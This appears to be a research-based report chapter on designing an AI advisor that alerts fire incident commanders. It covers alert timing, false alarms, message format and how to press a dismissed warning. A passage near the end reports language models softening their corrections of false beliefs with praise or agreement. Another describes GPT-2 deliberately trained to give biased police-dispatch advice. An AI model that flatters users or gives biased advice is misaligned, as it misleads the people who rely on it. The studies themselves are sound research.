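ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, bases its warnings on an explicit cost rule. A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either the current version of TCAS or ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant designed to replace it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers assigned a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision, calculating which action has the lowest expected cost from each possible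 arrangement of the two aircraft. The results are stored in a table that the system consults in flight. This calculation combines the cost rule with the counting back, and also takes into account what the system may learn by waiting.

Katz and colleagues give a simplified example in which two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, still some way apart. The best action is to wait, because it is not yet clear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below, and an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way. The table also gives no instruction when the aircraft are very close to colliding, since neither climbing nor descending can help any more. An incident advisor should be more willing to wait early on than to stay silent late. A crew that cannot get fully clear of the smoke may still get half clear, so a late warning usually has some value.

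Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and their crews obey it. These are strong results, but they cover the whole system and don't show how much the traffic advisory contributes. Warnings are also easier to act on in a cockpit than at a command post, because the pilot who hears one is at the controls, whereas the commander has to relay an order to people in smoke. The commander is also free to reject a recommendation to withdraw, while a pilot has a duty to follow a resolution advisory.

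### Choosing the moment

The advisor may be able to choose when to send a notice, between the time it becomes worth sending and the latest time it would be useful. The 5-point penalty for an interruption was an average. The penalty might be 10 if the advisor interrupts while the commander is assigning crews over the radio, but 2 a minute later, when the channel is quiet. The commander is also more likely to notice the message then, since people miss more alarms when their work is hard.

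Horvitz (1999) listed poor timing and too little thought about the costs and benefits of actions among the main problems with software agents. Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a web page about his research, describes prototypes that used machine learning to estimate a user's cognitive load and focus of attention. Looking back on such assistants, Horvitz (2007) wrote that they should keep weighing action against inaction and consider when to pause and learn more by asking or by further sensing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a review of more recent work on questions from AI agents, cites a study by Gulati and colleagues which found that the value of an answer depends on what is missing and how far the task has progressed when the answer arrives.

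Most of this research concerns office work and software, where a badly timed message disrupts concentration. It supports the idea that timing matters, but it doesn't provide a value for c at a fire. It is also unclear how an advisor could tell that a commander is busy. Radio traffic is easy to measure, but a commander who has gone quiet may be thinking hard. A button that lets the commander hold back notices for two minutes would give the advisor better information, as long as it could not hold back warnings about danger to life or delay any warning past its latest useful time.

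A blunter solution, used in aviation, is to rank warnings. According to EUROCONTROL, when a ground proximity warning sounds, TCAS withdraws any resolution advisory and shows traffic advisories without sound. It issues no new resolution advisory until ten seconds after the ground warning ends. Similarly, when a firefighter makes a distress call, an incident advisor could show less urgent notices silently on the map until the commander has dealt with the call. If the commander is handling a distress call when the smoke recommendation is due at 14:08, the advisor should take the recommendation to the deputy rather than wait, following the order of contacts already in the plan.

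### Searching, asking or carrying on

Sometimes the advisor interrupts because it needs information. Before it diverts water into the loading dock, for example, it should find out whether anyone is in there. It could search the radio transcripts, which takes none of the commander's time but may fail, or it could ask the commander. Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice for several AI agents that share one busy person. In each period, an agent can search for its missing fact or do work that does not depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep working or searching while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to delay, searching, sending a question and answering it, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

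In this model p is the chance that the records contain the fact at all, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. Each failure makes it likelier that the fact is missing. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If all earlier searches have failed, the probability is 0.21 for the second search, 0.14 for the third, and about 0.02 for the sixth.

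Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left can follow two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One tells it when to send its question. The other tells it when to stop searching while the question waits, and it follows from a cost rule: search again as long as

q(k) × (h + w/a) > s,

where s is the cost of a search, h the cost of the person's time in answering, w the cost of each period of delay, and a the chance that the person is available in a given period. A successful search saves the answer and also the expected wait, which is 1/a periods. In their example h and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and s is 0.1, so an agent that has already asked goes on searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on the cost of sending a question. It asks immediately if that cost is 1.5 or less, after one failure if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after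 six if it is 60.

Having other useful work to do can make an agent ask sooner, because it loses little by waiting for an answer, whereas every search takes time from that work. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves has a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, withdrawal lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 even though the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A fire service that judged its advisor by how seldom it asks could therefore end up with a worse one.

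Wang and colleagues show that when several agents have questions for one person, no urgency score based only on each agent's own situation always gives the best order for answering them. In their counterexample, delaying agent A carries a penalty of 4 per period, and a search would find its answer with probability 0.75. Delaying agent B carries a penalty of 1, and its search succeeds with probability 0.10. When only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total penalty of 6.100 against 6.135 for B first. Now add agent C, which has a low delay penalty but can get its answer only from the person. Answering B first is now better, with an expected total of 7.360 against 7.650 for A first, because A will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which frees the person for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so the questions have to be ranked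 together. A fire service with separate agents for pumps, traffic and hospital places should therefore route their questions to the commander through one queue.

An exact solution becomes too large to compute as agents are added. The paper's method instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks sharing the person, then adds the extra cost of sharing for every pair. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

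Coordination between agents contributed little to those savings. The full method saved only a further 1.1% on average compared with agents that each weighed searching against asking sensibly but ignored the others, though the gap widened to 12.1% with 48 tasks. One commander with three or four agents would therefore get most of the benefit if each agent stopped searching at the right time. The person's availability matters more than coordination. Always asking was 6% worse than the optimum when the person was always free, and 60% worse when the person was free a quarter of the time, which is closer to an incident commander's situation.

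The researchers also tested the policies with real language-model agents that chose suppliers for purchases, while a script played the human. The agents made no errors in 640 supplier choices. When the human's time was scarce and searches were costly, the full method saved 11.2% compared with agents that ignored one another, but each setting had only ten cases and the savings varied widely.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, that no agent acts on a guess, and that the probabilities are known. When the researchers set the person's availability too low by 0.2, the full method did worse on average than the one that ignores other agents. At a fire, the most dangerous assumption is that answers and successful searches are always correct. A transcript from 14:15 may describe the loading dock as empty when somebody walked in at 14:20, and a commander listening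 to two radios may answer the wrong question.

Delay also does the same harm in every period of the model, while at the warehouse the harm jumps once the latest useful time has passed. The planners can handle this by setting a deadline for the search. Suppose the advisor starts looking for word of anyone in the dock at 14:20, each search takes a minute, and it needs the answer by 14:26, when it is due to announce the diversion. If the operations chief needs three minutes to reply, the advisor must ask by 14:23, however promising the next search looks. That leaves time for three searches, which with the figures above find a report 52.5% of the time. Since a report may be out of date and a life may depend on the answer, the advisor should ask the chief at 14:20 and use the searches to check the reply.

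## False alarms and ignored alerts

Based on the planners' points, the advisor in the warehouse should interrupt the commander about smoke whenever the chance of harm is above 5%. Even if the advisor's estimates were perfect, 19 out of 20 warnings sent at a 5% chance of harm would be false alarms. Each warning might still be worth sending, but a commander who has stopped work for several false alarms may not stop for the next warning.

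### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Developers usually report sensitivity and specificity, but the person receiving the alerts mostly learns about precision. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is right, but not what share of real events triggers it.

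Precision also depends on how common the event is. If b is the share of cases in which the event really happens, then

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran software that analysed 169,049 emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Only 1,110 of the calls, about one in 152, concerned an arrest. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, the software flagged about 944 of them. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it also flagged 2.6% of the 167,939 other calls, producing about 4,366 false alerts. Precision was therefore 944 / (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%. If one call in ten had concerned an arrest, the same software would have had a precision of 78%.

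### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether these alerts helped dispatchers. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. The calls date from September 2018 to December 2019, so the software is several generations behind the language models of 2026. The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, it could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

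For each eligible call that the software flagged, the researchers randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The service received 226,130 calls, but a quarter went unanalysed because its servers could not handle the load. The software flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of these, showing the alert in 2,581 and hiding it in 2,661. They then excluded 4,588, which left 654. They excluded most of these because the Danish cardiac arrest registry showed no arrest. The rest were repeat calls, calls forwarded from other services, arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed and calls in which somebody had already begun resuscitation.

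Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Both groups took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. Dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of calls when they saw the alert and 61.9% when they did not. Yet across all the calls it analysed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%.

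A 95% confidence interval calculated from the two recognition rates runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8, so the result doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. But Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) overstate the result in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* when they write that the trial "validated" real-time support.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised all 54 of the arrests they missed among the 654. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A city with ambulances to spare might accept that, since a missed arrest is often fatal. Where ambulances are scarce, sending some of the 28 would delay care for another patient.

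### Why the alerts changed so little

One explanation is that the dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial compared only arrests that the software had flagged, and these were probably easier to recognise, because dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of them but only 77.5% of arrests overall. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but alerts could have raised recognition of the flagged arrests by at most 9.5 points.

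This can't explain why the dispatchers got no faster, because the software raised its alert early enough to help. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the software raised it, and those who did not see it took 22 seconds.

Dispatchers may have delayed because more than four in five alerts were false. A dispatcher who knew this might reasonably keep listening before sending a physician's vehicle. The alerts also came without a reason, so dispatchers had nothing specific to check with the caller. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that this lack of explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and low trust, but notes that no study has investigated why dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues regretted giving the dispatchers too little training.

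The trial can't separate these explanations because every dispatcher had the same software, the same unexplained alert and the same training. Low precision is probably part of the explanation, since better training would have taught dispatchers that most alerts were false. A trial that varied precision and training independently could show how much each contributed.

### What later dispatch trials found

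Later audits of the Copenhagen approach found much the same performance. One, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), found a sensitivity of 84.5% and a precision of 17.1%. The software tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. Lee and colleagues searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, only two of them randomised trials. Two of the 18 used large language models as their main method, and both relied on simulated calls or written scenarios. The review left out preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed some newer work.

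The second randomised trial took place at two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a randomly chosen half of cases the screen then marked the one with the highest predicted risk. The researchers judged the dispatcher's choice by a standard severity score based on the vital signs that ambulance crews later measured.

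Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have done so in 55.7%. Dispatchers who saw the advice followed it in 80.9% of cases, while those who did not see it chose the recommended patient in 54.0%. Following the advice every time would have raised accuracy to 72.2%.

The improvement is only just statistically significant (p = .047), and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could remove that significance. They also stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 cases. Some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when no advice appeared, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The odds of dispatchers following the advice fell by an estimated 2% a month. This trend was not statistically significant (p = .07),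 but if real, it would have more than halved those odds over the trial.

Unlike the dispatchers in Copenhagen, the Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they already had to choose between patients, so it did not interrupt them. It also could not be a false alarm in the usual sense, because one of the patients had to get the ambulance. An incident advisor could use the same approach for some of its work. For example, when the commander is about to assign a spare crew, it could mark the side of the warehouse where the fire is growing fastest.

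### The cry-wolf effect

Most warnings can't wait for the commander to ask, and the commander's response to them can depend on how accurate earlier warnings were. After many false alarms, people may respond slowly to true ones or ignore them, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect that pilots also show. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true.

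Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because they answer 75% of the true alarms and ignore 25% of the false ones.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed but changed how common faults were, which varied the alarms' precision (the share that were correct) from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or higher.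 Of the 35 people who worked with a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

Ignoring the alerts made sense in the experiment, which penalised missed faults and false alarms equally. It would be dangerous at a fire, where a missed alarm may kill someone.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against a reliable image of the container, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at 10% precision, people checked nearly every alarm, and 98% of their decisions were correct. But when precision was 50% or less, they completed about 60 orders in a second task, compared with 75 when they had no way to check. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds had little further effect. When people were given a third task, however, they went back to ignoring most alarms at 10% precision. An incident commander is probably closer to this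 last group, with several jobs in progress and little time to investigate.

The participants were students who had used the alarms for less than an hour. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied professionals, examining 497 alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths at five American facilities. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They could see the aircraft on radar, so they were in a similar position to the participants who could check the alarms. The study shows that false alerts don't always cause a cry-wolf effect, but it gives little reason to expect the same when a warning concerns something the commander can't see, such as a fire in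 a basement.

False alerts can be far more common than 47%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts. At a West African centre, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).

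False alarms may do more harm than badly timed ones. In one laboratory driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people detect hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner, even though it was only 80% reliable. In another, where the errors included false alarms, the sound gave no benefit at any level of reliability. The experiments also differed in how common hazards were, which may partly explain the contrasting results.

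### How many alarms a person can handle

Even true alerts become a problem if too many arrive at once. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have dealt with this for decades. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven as a key incident in alarm handling. The industry's best-known guide is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which published the fourth edition in 2024. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the alarm rates the guide then recommended with actual rates.

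| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Alarms still active, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The power industry had nearly 14 times the recommended average of one alarm every ten minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on the EEMUA guide and the American standard ISA-18.2 to define an "alarm flood". A flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. In a somewhat looser example, the control-system manufacturer Emerson sets an average target of one or two alarms every ten minutes and calls for action above three. It also suggests giving high priority to only about 5% of alarms.

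These limits are for operators whose job is mostly to watch a plant and answer its alarms, while a commander has other work to do. In the warehouse, the commander needs about three minutes to understand a serious warning and decide what to do, so one warning every ten minutes would take up 30% of the commander's time. Ten warnings in ten minutes would take half an hour to handle. The control-room average therefore works better as an upper limit for the commander than as a target.

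When alerts exceed the limit, the advisor can leave the least urgent notices on the map, as it does during a distress call, and watch for any that become urgent. Planners should not have the software discard the excess alerts, since the eleventh might come from a firefighter's motion sensor. If the advisor keeps having to hold back serious warnings to stay within the limit, the commander needs more help.

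### What the remedies cost

Planners can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold or by adding a second check before an alert goes out. The table applies both methods to the Copenhagen figures. The performance of each method is assumed for illustration.

| | Arrests flagged, of 1,110 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as tested | 944 | 4,366 | 17.8% |
| Stricter threshold: sensitivity 80%, half the false alerts | 888 | 2,183 | 28.9% |
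| Second check that passes 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones | 849 | 437 | 66.0% |
| Dispatchers without the software | 860 | about 680 | 55.8% |

Raising the threshold is the easiest change, but here it makes the software miss 56 more arrests, and most alerts are still false. The second check improves precision much more, but the software then flags slightly fewer arrests than the dispatchers recognised by themselves. It could still help if it caught arrests the dispatchers missed, but Hildt reports that the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients.

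The second check also has to use different evidence. If both checks rely on the same faulty transcript, they will often make the same mistake, and precision will improve much less than it does in the table. In the warehouse, a camera would be a better check on a basin gauge than a second program reading that gauge. The second check also takes time, and one lasting 20 seconds would have used up the software's entire lead over the Copenhagen dispatchers.

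The advisor could let the commander check each alert and make the check quick, for example by attaching the camera picture. Experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this, as long as the commander isn't overloaded. When an alert can't be checked, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders about how to respond, as airlines have for TCAS. For example, the plan could require a radio call every time a sensor signals that a firefighter is motionless, however many earlier alarms were false. This protects against the cry-wolf effect, but it means making a radio call for every false alarm.

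Graded alerts keep the less certain warnings but mark them as such. Manzey and colleagues cite research finding that people with no other information made better decisions when alarms indicated how likely a fault was. In the Swedish trial, the screen marked a patient in red when the model was more confident and in orange when it was less so. The red mark was on the sickest patient in 78.5% of cases and the orange mark in 67.4%, yet dispatchers followed the two at almost the same rate, 81.7% and 80.3%. If they had always followed red and used their own judgment on orange, their accuracy would have been 71.8%, nearly as good as always following the advice. Grades are therefore more likely to help if the plan sets a different response for each level. The main risk is that people may learn to ignore the lower level, including the few warnings there that matter.

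Grouping reduces the number of alerts while still reporting the event behind them. If a power cut silences six sensors, the advisor can send one message about the power cut. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, an unsigned guide and therefore a weak source, lists related techniques, such as hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement has gone off. Grouping can mislead the commander when the alerts have different causes. One of the six sensors may have failed because fire reached it, and a message about a power cut would hide that. The advisor should list the alerts in each group and never group an alert about a danger to life. Grouping also doesn't improve precision if the underlying alarm is false, although the commander then gets one false message instead of six.

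Sending uncertain warnings to a deputy protects the commander's attention, but the deputy then has to deal with them. Neither dispatch trial tested this. In the warehouse, the advisor might send the deputy any smoke warning between 5% and 20%, and send higher ones directly to the commander. The deputy could call the crew or look at the smoke, and pass on only the warnings that seemed real. But the deputy would receive the least precise alerts, and might grow tired of them as the commander would have. Checking also causes delay. If the deputy usually takes two minutes to check a warning, the advisor should send it straight to the commander whenever it would come too late to be useful if it arrived two minutes later.

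## What the escalation message should say

By 14:08, the warehouse advisor has good reason to interrupt the commander about the smoke. It can still waste the interruption with a message like this one:

> This is the incident advisor. Smoke could reach the crew on the eastern side at around 14:25, and they may need to move. Solvents in the building could make the smoke harmful to breathe. I have new readings from three stations, and the latest model run suggests that the wind shift I mentioned at 14:00 is now more likely.

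These 120 words take 48 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute. The commander waits some 45 seconds to hear when the smoke may arrive, and never hears how likely it is, when a decision is due or what the advisor recommends. A better version takes 36 words:

> The wind may shift on the east side. Toxic smoke could reach the eastern crew at 14:25. You have until 14:13 to decide whether they stay. I recommend withdrawing them now. The chance of smoke is 50%, up from 30%. I will send the next update at 14:11.

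The advisor should always give information in the same order: what is happening and where, what it threatens and by when, the decision needed, the recommended action, its confidence, and the time of the next update. The commander needs three minutes to decide, so the message must arrive by 14:10 to meet the 14:13 deadline.

With a fixed order, the commander knows when to listen for each item. If a distress call cuts the message off after five seconds, the commander has still heard about the smoke and the crew. The update time lets the commander stop thinking about the wind until 14:11. The weakness of this order is that the confidence level comes after the recommendation, so a commander who acts on the first four sentences may not realise that the smoke is only as likely as not. Planners should check in drills whether commanders hear the confidence level.

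### Formats already in use

Emergency workers have used fixed formats for years. Hospital staff use SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) to brief each other about patients. Fire crews give a CAN report of conditions, actions and needs, such as "heavy smoke on the second floor, searching, need another crew". British emergency services use METHANE for the first report from a major incident: major incident declared, exact location, type of incident, hazards, access, number of casualties, and emergency services present or required.

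| Advisor's message | SBAR | CAN | METHANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening, and where | Situation | Conditions | Exact location, type of incident |
| What it threatens, and by when | Assessment | Conditions | Hazards |
| Decision needed | No fixed place | Needs | Emergency services required |
| Recommended action | Recommendation | No fixed place | No fixed place |
| Confidence | No fixed place | No fixed place | No fixed place |
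| Next update | No fixed place | No fixed place | No fixed place |

The commander already knows where the fire is, so METHANE is better suited to a control room that knows nothing about the incident yet. SBAR is closest to what the advisor needs, but its second item is background, which the commander can look up on the map.

Studies of such formats report benefits, but the evidence is weak. Lazzari and Rabottini (2025), in *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, combined 29 studies and concluded that SBAR with an added introduction improves communication and reduces medical errors. Almost all the studies were cross-sectional, so they can show that the format is associated with better care but not that it causes the improvement. *Structured patient handover in high-risk areas*, a German review, cites a comparison of two hospitals in which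 reported communication errors were 11% at the hospital using SBAR and 31% at the other. The SBAR hospital also trained its whole team, handed out pocket cards and put up posters, any of which may have helped. The same review reports 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable events after hospitals introduced another format, I-PASS, alongside other measures.

A format doesn't by itself make people brief, so planners need to limit the length separately. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* compared 110 recorded handoffs from emergency physicians to internal medicine physicians before an SBAR variant was introduced with 110 afterwards. The average length rose from 2 minutes 15 seconds to 2 minutes 28 seconds. Physicians mentioned how severe the illness was in 14.5% of handoffs, up from 7.3%, but that change could be due to chance, as could the changes in most other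 items.

### Twenty seconds

Twenty seconds is a reasonable limit for a spoken alert, though it is a design choice rather than an experimental result. At 150 words a minute, that allows 50 words. Planners should count words as the commander will hear them, since "14:25" becomes "fourteen twenty-five". Counted that way, the short smoke warning has 42 words and takes about 17 seconds. If an alert won't fit, it probably requires two decisions from the commander, and the advisor should send the more urgent one first.

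For an urgent warning, the advisor can speak into the commander's earpiece and pin the same words to the map until the commander answers. Speech reaches a commander who is looking at the fire, but it doesn't last, and it takes up a radio channel that a trapped firefighter may need. Text stays on the screen but only helps if the commander looks there. The words should match so that the commander doesn't have to work out whether the two versions agree.

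The advisor should send the six items to the commander and make everything else available on request, including the wind readings, the map of predicted smoke and the forecast history. A small survey supports roughly this division. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 hospital physicians what information they would consider when an AI advised them about a blood transfusion. Seventeen would consider the recommended treatment, 15 the probability that the patient would need it, and 15 the patient data behind the advice. Only three would consider how the model was developed, and only three how well it performed. These preferences don't prove which information helps, and commanders should learn how well the model performs before a fire, since they may not ask during one.

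### Describing the danger or recommending an action

An escalation message can describe a danger, such as "Toxic smoke could reach the eastern crew," or recommend a response, such as "I recommend withdrawing them." A recommendation saves the commander thinking time, but if the advisor is wrong, it can also lead the commander to make the same mistake.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the two kinds of wording online in 2021. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who each read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police, choosing the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the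 man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it identified him as Muslim or did not mention his religion.

One group decided without AI. The other four received advice from a biased or unbiased language model, given as either instructions or flags. An instruction read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and a flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The researchers created the biased version by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences until it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

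Participants without AI showed no detectable bias. Clinicians given biased instructions had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times the odds for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary didn't mention. Non-experts given biased instructions had 1.55 and 1.72 times the odds, respectively. Neither group showed detectable bias when given biased flags. The table shows how much advice to call the police changed the odds that people did so, where 1 means no effect.

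| | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

There is strong evidence that people follow biased instructions more than biased flags, but weaker evidence that flags remove the resulting bias. For clinicians judging African-American men, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 2.25 with instructions and from 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, so the two overlap widely. Flags also seem to weaken good advice, since clinicians followed the unbiased model less when it only flagged a risk. Adam and colleagues measured bias and agreement rather than accuracy, so their experiment can't show which wording leads to better decisions overall.

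GPT-2 is now obsolete, but the experiment tested how people react to wording, and those reactions probably change more slowly than the models. Few researchers have followed it up. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025 and found only two on wording, one of them by Adam and colleagues. In the other, assertive advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes towards the AI. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

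Mastrianni and colleagues came closer to an incident commander's situation by adding a time limit. They gave 35 trauma providers 12 simulated cases of injured children, each read aloud in about 90 seconds, then allowed 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed blood or brain surgery. The providers worked with no AI, with a display that summarised the case as it unfolded, or with the same display plus a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

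With both summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those without AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of help. The recommendation may also have contributed less than the 1.80 figure suggests. Among final answers that people chose before the reading ended, when nobody had yet seen a recommendation, 64% were right in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% with the summary alone. Some people later replaced a wrong early answer, which raises the 64% figure, but only 15 switched to the right answer after a correct recommendation, too few to explain the whole gap.

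Wrong recommendations did little harm in this experiment. In 71 decisions, people saw a wrong recommendation before finishing, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two. In another six, they gave their first answer after seeing the wrong recommendation, and that answer was wrong. Most people had already made up their minds, which may have protected them. Participants in the hotline experiment, by contrast, received the advice along with the case. But specialists don't always resist AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion.

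The early notice at 14:00 could give the commander similar protection, because the commander then has eight minutes to form a view before the advisor recommends withdrawal. If there is no time for a notice, the advisor should at least state the danger before the action it recommends.

A recommendation is worth its risk when working out the options would use up the time left to act, when the advisor has done well on that kind of decision in drills, and when a mistaken action would do much less harm than a late one. The withdrawal meets the first condition, and it meets the last because a crew that leaves needlessly can come back. A description is safer when the choice depends mainly on values. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that recommendations contain value judgements that the person deciding may never have endorsed. "Withdraw the crew", for example, depends on the planners'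 view that withdrawal does 40 points of harm. If the commander had to choose between saving the warehouse and saving the houses beside it, the advisor should describe the probable harm from each choice without recommending either. Zeiser warns that descriptions can carry values too, though less obviously. An advisor that mentioned only the houses would be steering the decision.

### Pressing a warning that the commander dismisses

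Junior pilots and nurses have often noticed a danger and failed to press the point with a superior. *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* lists hierarchy among the causes of ineffective handovers. Aviation and medicine therefore teach graded assertiveness, in which a person objects more firmly at each step. Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a pilot who challenges the other pilot twice without an adequate response takes over the controls, since the other may be incapacitated. Medical teams have a milder version, in which a person takes the concern to someone more senior after two such challenges. They also learn increasingly firm phrases, from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue".

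An AI advisor should borrow the steps but not the claims about feelings. A commander learns something when a calm colleague says she is uncomfortable, because she rarely says it. The same words from software mean little unless planners define them. "Concern" could mean that harm is likely enough to justify an interruption, "I advise against this" that it is likely enough to justify a recommendation, and "safety issue" that somebody may be hurt and the time to prevent it is running out. The advisor should also skip the pilot's last step and leave the decision with the commander.

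The advisor must make its disagreement obvious. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how language models correct people who believe something false. When a request for information contained a false statement, 29% of replies across seven models mixed disagreement with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. In a study of 300 people, only an explicit statement that the claim was wrong reliably shifted English and German speakers towards the truth. Even then, they rated the false statements as inaccurate less than half the time. For Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect disagreement worked. The study averaged 25 people for each wording in each language, so that difference needs a larger test, but a fire service should still try out its phrases on its own commanders.

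How the advisor presses its point should depend on how the commander responds.

| Commander's response | What the advisor does |
|---|---|
| No sign of having heard | Repeats the message once in the same words, then calls the deputy |
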